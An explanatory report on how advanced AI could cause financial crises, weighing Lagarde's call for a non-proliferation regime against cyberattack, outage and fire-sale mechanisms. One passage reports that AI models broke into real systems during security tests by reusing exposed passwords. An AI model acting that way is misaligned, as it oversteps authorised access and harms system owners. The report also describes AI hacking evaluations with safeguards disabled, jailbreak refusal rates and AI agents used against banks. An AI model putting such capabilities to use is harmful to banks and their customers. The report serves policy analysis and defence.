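# Systemic financial risk from advanced AI and proposals for an international non-proliferation regime

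## How financial crises spread and what non-proliferation means

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until payments, credit or markets stop working for the wider economy. A bank can fail without this effect if its customers move their accounts elsewhere. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders around the world stopped trusting one another within days, and companies that had never dealt with Lehman could not borrow. Artificial intelligence is relevant to this risk because banks use it, criminals use it against banks, and investors have put very large sums into the companies that build it.

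On 17 June 2026, Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned that AI could cause financial crises. She called for global governance of AI modelled on the non-proliferation agreements of the Cold War, through which states tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The ECB sets interest rates for the euro and directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

### Lagarde's warning and her request

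At a symposium in Venice on work in the age of AI, Lagarde said that financial crises have destroyed more jobs and savings in recent history than technology ever has. The best service the ECB could do Europeans, she therefore argued, was to make sure that AI did not turn into a financial crisis, as the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *ECB*.

The warning was partly about the stock market. Technology investment in the United States had passed the level of the dot-com bubble, and seven companies made up almost a third of the American market. Lagarde said that when share prices and private debt rise strongly together, a financial crisis follows within two years one time in seven, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Markets*. She added that private debt was growing only modestly and that she saw no such crisis forming, a much milder assessment than the headlines gave. The warning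 was also about Europe's reliance on a handful of companies in one foreign country. Users had lost access to the most advanced AI models for 90 minutes the weekend before, which Lagarde took as a sign of this reliance, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*.

Lagarde also conceded that "we cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," as The Next Web reported in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). Most of her practical proposals were ways for Europe to prepare: a single European capital market, careful oversight, and letters telling bank chiefs to spend seriously on resilience, after an ECB test of 109 banks against an AI-powered cyberattack. Her concession is hard to reconcile with her appeal to non-proliferation, since a non-proliferation agreement is meant to stop something. The two are consistent only if the aim is to keep certain AI capabilities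 out of certain hands while the technology as a whole goes ahead. It is hard to tell whether Lagarde meant that in June, because The Next Web only paraphrases the non-proliferation passage.

Her later speech is clearer. On 1 October she opened a conference of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches over the financial system as a whole and which she also chairs, with an address that the ECB published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). About 90 per cent of the euro area's significant banks already used generative AI, she said, and she named three areas of risk, which the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı set out in *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*:

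- In financial markets, AI agents (systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step) could amplify shocks and distort or manipulate prices.
- In cyber resilience, AI has cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw in a system from weeks to hours.
- In geopolitics, the most advanced models come from the United States and China, and rising tension could cut off Europe's access without warning.

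Lagarde herself drew the comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own nuclear capacities while they continued to compete, and worked to prevent the weapons from spreading. She argued that it would be short-sighted for Washington to see a global agreement on AI merely as a way to slow it down, because every state has an interest in protecting critical systems and keeping the technology from malicious actors. Lagarde has also argued for global rules on wider grounds. At an event held by the Osservatorio for Independent Thinking, she hoped for an international framework that included both the United States and China before an accident happened, the Italian agency Radiocor reported in *Bce*. She spoke of AI with a life of its own and no off switch, and of a malicious actor sending an air traffic control system out of control. These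 worries are serious but not financial, and a treaty written to address them might look quite different from one written to protect banks.

A week before Venice, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also warned that AI of the class of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, "can be used to destroy the financial system". The IMF monitors the world's economies and lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), where the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the major economies agree on non-binding standards, had called for stronger safeguards. In Britain, the Bank of England sets interest rates, supervises banks and insurers, and watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

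These bodies have far more influence over banks than over the companies that make AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, that the main AI developers are outside the authority of financial supervisors. This partly explains why a central banker would ask for a treaty.

### Five sources of systemic risk

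Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources, all of them older than AI.

Liquidity mismatch means having debts that can fall due at short notice and assets that take time to sell. Someone whose savings are all in a flat cannot pay a repair bill due on Friday, even if the flat is worth far more than the bill. Banks are always in this position, because depositors can withdraw their money today while mortgages are repaid over decades.

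Common exposure means that many institutions depend on the same asset, software, model or provider, so one failure hits them all at once. If most families in a town live on wages from one factory and it closes, they all fall behind on the rent in the same month, even though they owe each other nothing.

Financial crises can spread through interconnectedness, where institutions owe each other money and one late payment can lead to another. For example, if a customer pays a builder late, the builder may pay the plumber late, and the plumber may then miss an instalment on the van.

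Lack of substitutes means that when a provider fails, nobody else can take over its work in time. If an island's only ferry breaks down, for example, the island has no other way to get food. Payment and settlement systems often have no ready substitute either.

Leverage is investing with borrowed money. A buyer who puts £20,000 of savings into a £200,000 house loses half of those savings if the price falls by 5 per cent, and all of them if it falls by 10.

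Leverage, overnight borrowing and common exposure do most of their damage in combination. For example, a fund might own £100 million of bonds, bought with £5 million of its own money and £95 million in overnight loans, from lenders who will not let it hold more than 20 times its own money. If bond prices fall by 1 per cent, the fund has £99 million of bonds and £4 million of its own money, which supports only £80 million of bonds. It then has to sell £19 million of bonds, nearly a fifth of its holdings. If other funds hold the same bonds on the same terms, they have to sell too, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales. This is called a fire sale. Leverage makes the first sale necessary, the overnight loans make it urgent, and the common exposure spreads the selling to other funds.

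Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven features of AI that can make the five sources worse, in order of importance:

1. AI systems are hard for users and authorities to monitor.
2. A few companies supply them, which creates single points of failure.
3. Many firms use similar models, and so take similar positions.
4. Good performance in calm times breeds too much trust.
5. Faster transactions and reactions make a downward spiral harder to stop.
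6. Opacity makes it easier to conceal information on purpose.
7. Malicious actors can use AI for fraud, cyberattacks and market manipulation.
8. False output can mislead many people at once.
9. Models that learn from past data cope badly with events that have no precedent.
10. Nobody has settled who is legally liable for what an AI does.
11. Users who cannot understand a system may run when they discover a flaw in it.

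Malicious use ranks only seventh. Most of the features above it arise when respectable firms buy AI lawfully and use it as intended, so keeping AI from criminals or hostile states would change them little. The ranking is limited evidence, though, because it dates from December 2025, before Mythos, and comes from an executive summary that Google's AI tool NotebookLM first drafted and the four economists then edited extensively. They also warn that the uses of AI now getting attention may not be the ones most likely to create systemic risk.

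### Triggers and vulnerabilities

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, criticizes people who discuss the subject by listing possible triggers, such as a cyberattack, a faulty model, a fast and volatile market, or a fall in the price of AI shares. Such a list is not an analysis of systemic risk, Danielsson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides. A trigger is the event that starts the trouble, but whether the trouble spreads depends on vulnerabilities, which are standing weaknesses.

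The same trigger can have very different results. Firms and market infrastructure operators contain most cyberattacks, at some cost, and the public never hears of them. Danielsson asks what the same attack would do on 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman, or on 16 March 2020, when investors were scrambling for cash at the start of the pandemic. On such a day, a payment that fails to arrive looks like evidence that the sending bank is insolvent, and the people who would normally fix the problem are already in emergency meetings about something else. Danielsson calls this the double coincidence and concludes that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock.

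Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading through the system on a normal day and a 1 in 10 chance during a crisis, and that the system is in crisis 1 per cent of the time. An attack at a random moment then has about a 1 in 500 chance of spreading, and about half of that risk comes from crises. Halving the number of attacks would halve the risk. Making the system robust during crises would have about the same effect, and would also help against triggers unrelated to AI. An attacker who waits for a crisis, as a patient state might, has a 1 in 10 chance of success, so an average over ordinary days is nearly useless for estimating the risk from such an attacker.

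Danielsson reduces the usual worries about AI to four vulnerabilities. The first is cyberattack under the double coincidence. The second is monoculture, where banks and their supervisors rely on the same few models and so see and miss the same risks at the same time. The third is an imbalance in supervision, where private AI can search a fixed rulebook for ways to take risk that don't show up in the reported figures, while supervisors still read reports at human speed. The fourth is the use of AI to manage banks' cash, which could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

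Cheaper cyberattacks are the item that fits the list least well. They add triggers, and count as a vulnerability only because the system may already be fragile when they occur. The other three items fit the five sources well. Monoculture is a common exposure, often without a substitute; fast cash management makes liquidity mismatch more dangerous; and weak supervision lets leverage build up unseen. Danielsson concludes that AI amplifies familiar weaknesses rather than replacing them, so a crisis in which AI does great harm might start with something unrelated to AI.

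### Four ways to control a dangerous technology

Lagarde's comparison with the Cold War covers several policies that are easy to run together.

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to states or groups that do not have it. It does not by itself require those who already have the capability to give it up. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. For AI, non-proliferation would mean keeping the most capable models away from criminals and from governments that lack them.

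In arms control, states that already have a capability agree on limits to what they may build, hold or do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, though each remained able to destroy the other. An AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to cap the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train a model.

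Disarmament removes the capability altogether. South Africa disarmed around 1990, when it dismantled its six nuclear bombs. Governments could in principle order companies to delete a model. The order would achieve little against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies.

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. A government can adopt one without a treaty or the consent of the countries it affects, and can change it quickly. States often use export controls to carry out non-proliferation agreements, but they can also use them to hold back commercial rivals.

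The precedent that Lagarde cited in October included both of the first two policies. Limiting the superpowers' own arsenals was arms control, and trying to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons was non-proliferation. Her wish to keep AI from malicious actors calls for non-proliferation. Her appeal to Washington and Beijing points to arms control as well, since the United States and China have the frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. But Lagarde also fears that Europe could lose access to American models, and a strict rule against spreading frontier AI might cause that unless it guaranteed access for countries that do not build such models.

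So any proposed regime must act on the cause of the financial harm, and be possible to check and enforce, before it can count as a reply to her warning. A rule that keeps a hacking model from a criminal group may prevent an attack on a bank, but it does nothing about a hundred banks whose properly licensed AI agents all decide to sell on the same afternoon. To check and enforce the regime, each state must be able to find out whether the others are keeping their promises and penalize those that stop.

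## Cyberattacks and outages in software that many banks share

Non-proliferation is better suited to cyberattacks than to any other way AI could harm the financial system. But hackers have been breaking into banks for decades, and the damage has almost always stayed within one firm. AI would turn cyberattacks into a systemic risk only if it caused the damage to spread to more firms.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, five IMF staff members (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) expect few entirely new kinds of attack but worry about the scale of attacks. Banks run on the same operating systems, cloud services, open-source code and payment networks, and AI lets an attacker find a flaw in one of these sooner and use it against many institutions at almost the same time.

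### From a software flaw to a run on banks

An attack has to get through five stages before it harms the wider economy, and it can fail at any of them.

The attacker first has to find a flaw in software that many banks run, and find it before the maker does. Security specialists call this a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't yet know about it. A flaw in one bank's own mobile app would probably affect only that bank.

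Next, the attacker has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, and run it against many banks before they install a patch. The first computer the attacker reaches is rarely one that moves money, so the attacker then has to work through the network to the systems that do. A bank can prevent this by dividing its network into compartments with separate logins. The damage becomes systemic only if the compartments fail at many banks at once, or at one institution that the others cannot do without.

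For an attack or outage to cause a crisis, it must stop payments or settlement (the final handover of money or securities that completes a deal) for longer than the financial system can tolerate. Most institutions can switch to a second site or restore their records from a backup. These measures fail if the second site runs the same flawed software, or if the attacker has altered the records so that nobody knows which balances are right. Short stoppages happen without a crisis. CHAPS, through which British banks make large payments, broke down in August 2023, and the euro area's TARGET services broke down in February 2025. Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that technical failures can disrupt core markets, but the operators had both running again within a day.

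While payments are down, banks that the attacker never touched can run short of cash. For example, Bank A might owe Bank B €3 billion this morning, while Bank B has €2 billion of its own and must pay other banks €4 billion at noon. If an attack takes A offline before it pays, B is €2 billion short, even though it is financially sound. The central bank can lend B the money against good securities. The shortage spreads only if many banks are in B's position and the loans come too late, perhaps because the securities are stuck in a settlement system that has also stopped.

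Finally, people have to lose confidence in sound banks. This is most likely in Danielsson's double coincidence, when the attack comes during another crisis. Once withdrawals spread to banks the attack did not reach, repairing the software is no longer enough to end the crisis.

### Twenty banks and one shared component

A calculation shows why shared software matters so much at the early stages. Suppose 20 banks each have a 2 per cent chance of a crippling breach in any year, and the system can cope with four such breaches but not five.

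If each of 20 banks has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of five or more in one year is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20 − k) for every k from 5 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. There are 15,504 ways to choose five banks, so the chance of exactly five breaches is 15,504 × 0.02^5 × 0.98^15, or about 0.0000366. Adding the chance of six or more brings the total to about 0.0000386, or 1 in 26,000.

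Suppose instead that half of each bank's risk comes from a component that all 20 use. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker breaks the component and cripples every bank, and each bank has a separate 1 per cent chance of a breach of its own. Each bank's total risk is still about 2 per cent, and the average number of breaches is still 0.4 a year. But the chance of five or more banks being breached in the same year is now about 1 in 100, some 260 times higher than if their risks were independent. Even if the shared component accounted for only a tenth of each bank's risk, the chance would be about 1 in 500.

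A supervisor who examined these banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. The banks would also have little reason to care, since switching suppliers would cost a bank money without changing its own risk. This is a good reason for public authorities to step in. Adrian and colleagues make the same point more generally when they write that private incentives for cybersecurity may fall short of what society needs.

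A large supplier probably writes safer software than 20 banks would on their own, which lowers the number of breaches in an average year. But the shared component would have to be about 270 times safer than in the example to bring the risk of five banks being breached together back to 1 in 26,000.

### The race between exploit and patch

A patch protects a bank only if the bank installs it before an attacker has a working exploit. For years attackers were slow enough for banks to do this. A researcher who found a serious flaw would tell the software's maker privately and often allow 90 days for a patch. Specialists needed more time to write an exploit, so banks could test the patch properly before installing it.

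AI lets attackers work faster, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026). An attacker can find the flaw that a patch repairs by comparing the program before and after the patch. The latest models can reportedly go from there to a working exploit in well under a day. The ESRB expects some "unpatchable" periods, in which no bank can test and install a patch as fast as an attacker can build an exploit from it.

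Suppose a bank needs five days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, the bank has more than two weeks to spare. If they need only eight hours, the bank is open to attack for four days and 16 hours. With 30 serious flaws a year, and no overlap between the periods of exposure, the bank would be open to attack for 140 days a year. Halving the patching time would still leave it exposed for 65 days.

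Rushing patches is also risky, because patches sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect. If each rushed patch has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a major outage, a bank that installs 30 in a year has a 14 per cent chance of at least one. Patching also removes the systemic risk only when nearly every bank has done it. If an attacker breaks the shared component in the 20-bank example and each bank has a 50 per cent chance of having patched it, five or more banks are still breached in 99 per cent of cases. If each bank has a 90 per cent chance of having patched, that figure falls to 6 per cent, and the yearly risk of five or more banks being breached together falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,700.

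The real figures point the same way, though they don't measure AI's part in the change. Adrian and colleagues show that the average time between a flaw being published and the first confirmed attack has fallen markedly since 2018, and that a growing share of these attacks happen on or before the day the flaw is published. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, so it has an interest in alarming figures.

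The rise in patches is easier to confirm. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. So defenders are finding many of these flaws first, but each patch starts another race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and banks installing the fix. Banks used to fix the most serious flaws immediately and leave the rest for later. The ESRB doubts that this can continue when hundreds of flaws are serious and a model can combine several minor ones into a dangerous attack.

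### What AI models have done in tests

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release, led financial authorities to take AI-enabled cyberattacks more seriously. In Anthropic's own tests, it found thousands of serious zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. On a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, the model scored 84 per cent, against 15.2 per cent for the best earlier model. Adrian and colleagues, who collected these results, stress that these abilities came with general progress in programming and reasoning, and that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for them. Any developer whose models get much better at writing software may therefore find that they also get good at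 hacking, which makes it hard to control hacking models separately from other models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, independently tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. *The Last Ones*, the range it used in April, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on *Cooling Tower*, a range built around industrial equipment.

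A newer version of Mythos Preview solved both ranges in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of them, so the progress was not limited to one company (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, *Zero Energy*. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route in for the models to find. It followed many best practices in cyber defence, and the NCSC reviewed its design. OpenAI's two newest models took it over every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

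| Test reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

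GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try all 20 banks in the earlier example for $3,360.

A bank would still be a harder target than Zero Energy. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start, as Thesis9 pointed out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The missing security team is probably the most important difference, since a good team would have many chances to notice an intruder that spent 15 hours inside its network. Zero Energy was also an ordinary company network, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a clearing house or a payment system.

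AISI also said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would stop many casual criminals, but not a state that had stolen the model or someone using an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards.

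Results on real products are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether the model could find zero-days in real software and hardware. It solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the three lower classes. So the best public models of December 2026 can take over a reasonably secure company network that nobody is guarding, but they have not yet solved the hardest challenges on real products.

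### Attacks on financial firms so far

The first known case of AI agents hacking financial firms came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026 (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). By mid-October the attacks had reached 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was possibly a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The attacker had used Artex, a Chinese tool that automatically tests a company's defences, with the AI models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026).

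It is unclear whether the 16 firms shared a flawed program, and the breaches may not have required one. Regulators who reviewed 555 financial firms found security deficiencies at 130, and an automated tool can try the same few attacks on every firm in a country. The 20-bank calculation leaves out this second way for breaches to cluster, in which firms have similar weaknesses and an attacker can use automation to test them all.

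The Korean attacker took data without disrupting payments, but confidence may still have suffered. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell by 3 per cent at the five largest banks in the 11 days after 30 September, from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won. Customers move money for many reasons, so the breaches may have caused all, some or none of the fall. A healthy bank can easily pay out 3 per cent of its demand deposits, but a fall of that size would matter more if payments had also stopped.

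Other attackers have targeted more firms or gone further. A group known as CyberCartel used agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. In India, the government's cyber emergency team warned in November that attackers with AI had abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The Indian attackers moved money, which the Korean attacker apparently did not. But stealing through a payment system is very different from shutting it down, because a thief needs the system to keep working.

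In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that attackers were relying on freely available hacking tools and on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A non-proliferation regime that restricted only the most capable models would probably have prevented few of the attacks that financial firms have suffered so far, because those attacks used models that were on sale or free to download and exploited weaknesses that the victims could have fixed.

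### Outages without an attacker

Shared software can also fail without an attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

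The large payment systems kept working that day, so the financial damage stopped at the third stage. The cause is still worrying, because CrowdStrike's product was meant to protect the computers and updated itself automatically to keep up with attackers. As the time for patching shrinks, banks will have to accept more automatic updates with less testing.

A bank can also depend on a provider for a service that it can't run itself. Adrian and colleagues treat this as a separate danger from shared code, since a handful of companies supply both cloud computing and the most capable AI models. If a bank uses an AI model to check payments for fraud and the model's provider goes down, the bank has to hold the payments back or let them through unchecked. When only one bank is affected, it can assign more staff to check payments or switch to another provider. If a hundred banks try to switch providers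 on the same morning, the other providers may not have enough capacity.

Banks can share a provider without knowing it. Two banks might choose different software companies as a precaution, but both companies might rent computers from the same cloud provider. The EU keeps a register of financial firms' technology suppliers, but the ESRB cautions that it may miss such dependencies further down the chain, and some firms are exempt. New rules for critical third parties (outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once) address part of the problem. They can't help if a foreign government orders a provider to cut off its customers, as happened with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

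AI models have also broken into computer systems without anyone planning a crime. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). None of these developers was a criminal or a hostile state, so a treaty that kept frontier models with responsible companies would not reduce this risk unless it also governed how those companies test them.

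### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB report includes three imagined scenarios, in order of severity. The ESRB attaches no probabilities to them and does not offer them as predictions.

In the mildest scenario, organised criminals obtain capable models and attack small banks, investment funds and cryptocurrency firms. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and the authorities have to take over one bank. Customers of small banks move their savings to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them. The financial system as a whole keeps working. Events in South Korea in October were a little like this, except that deposits fell at the largest banks.

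In the middle scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy. Within three months they have hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Payments continue as normal, but European banks lose their secrets to foreign competitors and, over the years, market share as well. A non-proliferation regime could produce this outcome if the states that kept the technology used it against everyone else.

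In the gravest scenario, a hostile state acquires an AI model and prepares to attack payment, clearing and settlement systems. Intelligence services know the state has the model but expect it to strike military and energy targets. Fearing that the model is about to leak, the state attacks early, floods the public with false information about the banks, and gives the model to criminals, who join the attack. Backup systems can't cope, and the damage is systemic.

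Only this last scenario gets through all five stages, and only if several things go wrong. The intelligence services misjudge the target, the payment systems fail to detect the intruders, and European institutions have neither a comparable model for their own defence nor a system for warning one another. Each of these failures is believable, but the scenario also requires a government willing to wreck the European financial system and live with the consequences. AI makes the attack easier for a government that is already willing, but it does not obviously make such a government more likely.

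### Why no cyber incident has yet caused a financial crisis

Sceptics can point to a long record of cyber incidents that did not become financial crises. More recently, they have noted that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI examined this argument in its review of the evidence on Mythos.

The ESRB replies that the good record depended on certain conditions. Attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and a coordinated attack on many institutions took a lot of skilled people and money. AI weakens all of these conditions, so the past becomes a poorer guide. The record was never very strong evidence anyway. In the 20-bank example with a shared component, a disastrous year comes about once a century, so the chance of 20 years without one is 82 per cent. A quiet 20 years is therefore almost as likely in the dangerous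 system as in the safe one. For the same reason, pessimists can't show from experience that the danger is as high as 1 in 100.

A more technical objection is that much of a bank's most important software is old or specially written, and attackers know little about it. Adrian and colleagues list AI's more limited effectiveness against such software as a mitigating factor, but they also argue that AI can help attackers read old and specialised programming languages that few human hackers know. Specialised software also often comes from small vendors that are slow to supply patches, especially in poorer countries, so a flaw stays open for longer once someone finds it. Attackers may not even need to break into a bank's core software, because an intruder who controls the computers that staff use to operate it can still cause serious trouble. Lee reported in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly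 audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026) that South Korean regulators were looking into weaknesses in internal support systems. Specialised software does help protect against a single attack that hits every bank in the same way, but it protects an individual bank much less.

The best argument against alarm is that defenders can use the same models. AI can search a bank's code for flaws, spot unusual behaviour on its network and isolate infected computers faster than people can. The record number of patches in 2026 suggests this is already happening. The ESRB thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier technologies did, but expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term.

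That advantage comes mostly from how organisations work. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Martin reported. An attacker whose agent crashes a computer can try the next bank, but a bank whose defensive agent makes a mistake may shut down its own payment system. Banks therefore test changes, keep records for their supervisors and wait for vendors, which takes time that attackers don't need to spend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and preparing to patch within hours, which could save banks some of that time.

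Adrian and colleagues doubt that restricting access to a few models can be enough, because the abilities will spread. They place more emphasis on containing breaches and recovering quickly. Restrictions could still delay attackers while banks and software makers repair their systems. But the repairs would go faster with the best models, so a regime that also kept those models from most of the world's defenders would waste much of the time it gained.

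## AI agents that sell or withdraw money at the same time

AI could also cause a financial crisis without anyone attacking a bank. If many firms use AI agents that react to the same news in the same way, the agents may all sell the same asset, or take money out of the same bank, within minutes, even though each agent is doing what its owner wanted.

### How ten funds turn a small loss into a large one

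In the earlier example of a fire sale, a fund had assets of 100, of which 5 was its own money (equity). Its lenders would not let it hold assets worth more than 20 times its equity, so when prices fell by 1 per cent, it had to sell assets worth 19.

The same calculation applies to any fund at its leverage limit. A fund with equity E and a leverage limit of L starts with assets of L × E. After a loss of x, it holds L × E − x but may hold only L × (E − x), so it has to sell (L − 1) × x. A loss of 1 therefore forces sales of 19 at a leverage of 20, and 4 at a leverage of 5.

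One such fund does little harm. Suppose every 100 of sales lowers the price by 0.5 per cent. The fund's sales of 19 then lower it by about 0.1 per cent, and the selling soon dies out. But ten identical funds sell 190 between them, which lowers the price by another 0.95 per cent. That is nearly as much as the initial fall, so all ten are over their limit again.

| Round | Fall in price | Each fund's assets after the fall | Each fund's equity | Each fund then sells |
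|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 99.0 | 4.00 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 0.95% | 79.2 | 3.24 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0.72% | 64.3 | 2.77 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.44% | 55.2 | 2.53 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.23% | 50.4 | 2.41 | 2.2 |

Each round of sales is smaller than the last because the funds have less left to sell. By the end, the price has fallen about 3.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and each fund has sold half its bonds and lost more than half its equity.

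Now suppose that five of the funds have lenders who demand sales only once the price has fallen by 2 per cent. The other five sell as before, but the price settles about 1.7 per cent down, so the first five never have to sell. All ten funds still own the same bonds with the same leverage, but the difference in triggers removes most of the extra fall. It doesn't help against a larger shock, because an initial fall of 1.3 per cent would carry the price past 2 per cent and force the first five to sell as well.

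AI agents could make simultaneous selling worse by giving more funds the same trigger to sell and by shortening the time between rounds of selling, so buyers have less time to enter the market.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated selling caused a crash long before modern AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position for seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

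As the futures price plunged, buyers became scarce, and the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back after the pause, and the futures price began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many computers that normally offer to buy them had withdrawn, and over the next few minutes a few well-known shares sold for one cent. Buyers then returned to those shares, and the market recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes of its lowest point. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

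Prices recovered because nothing had happened to the companies themselves, so anyone with cash could see a bargain once the selling paused. The main seller also had no lender forcing it to sell, and the episode ended before lenders could demand money from investors whose shares had fallen.

Leveraged funds would have fared worse. If the bond price in the ten-fund example fully recovered, each fund would still have only about 4 of its original 5 of equity, because it sold half its bonds as the price fell. Prices also don't always recover quickly. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as they fell, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day and took almost two years to regain their earlier peak.

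### Same model, same news or same trigger

AI agents at separate firms could act alike because they run on the same model, read the same information, or follow the same rule for cutting risk. The 2026 experiments suggest that the shared model matters less than the other two, although most warnings have focused on it.

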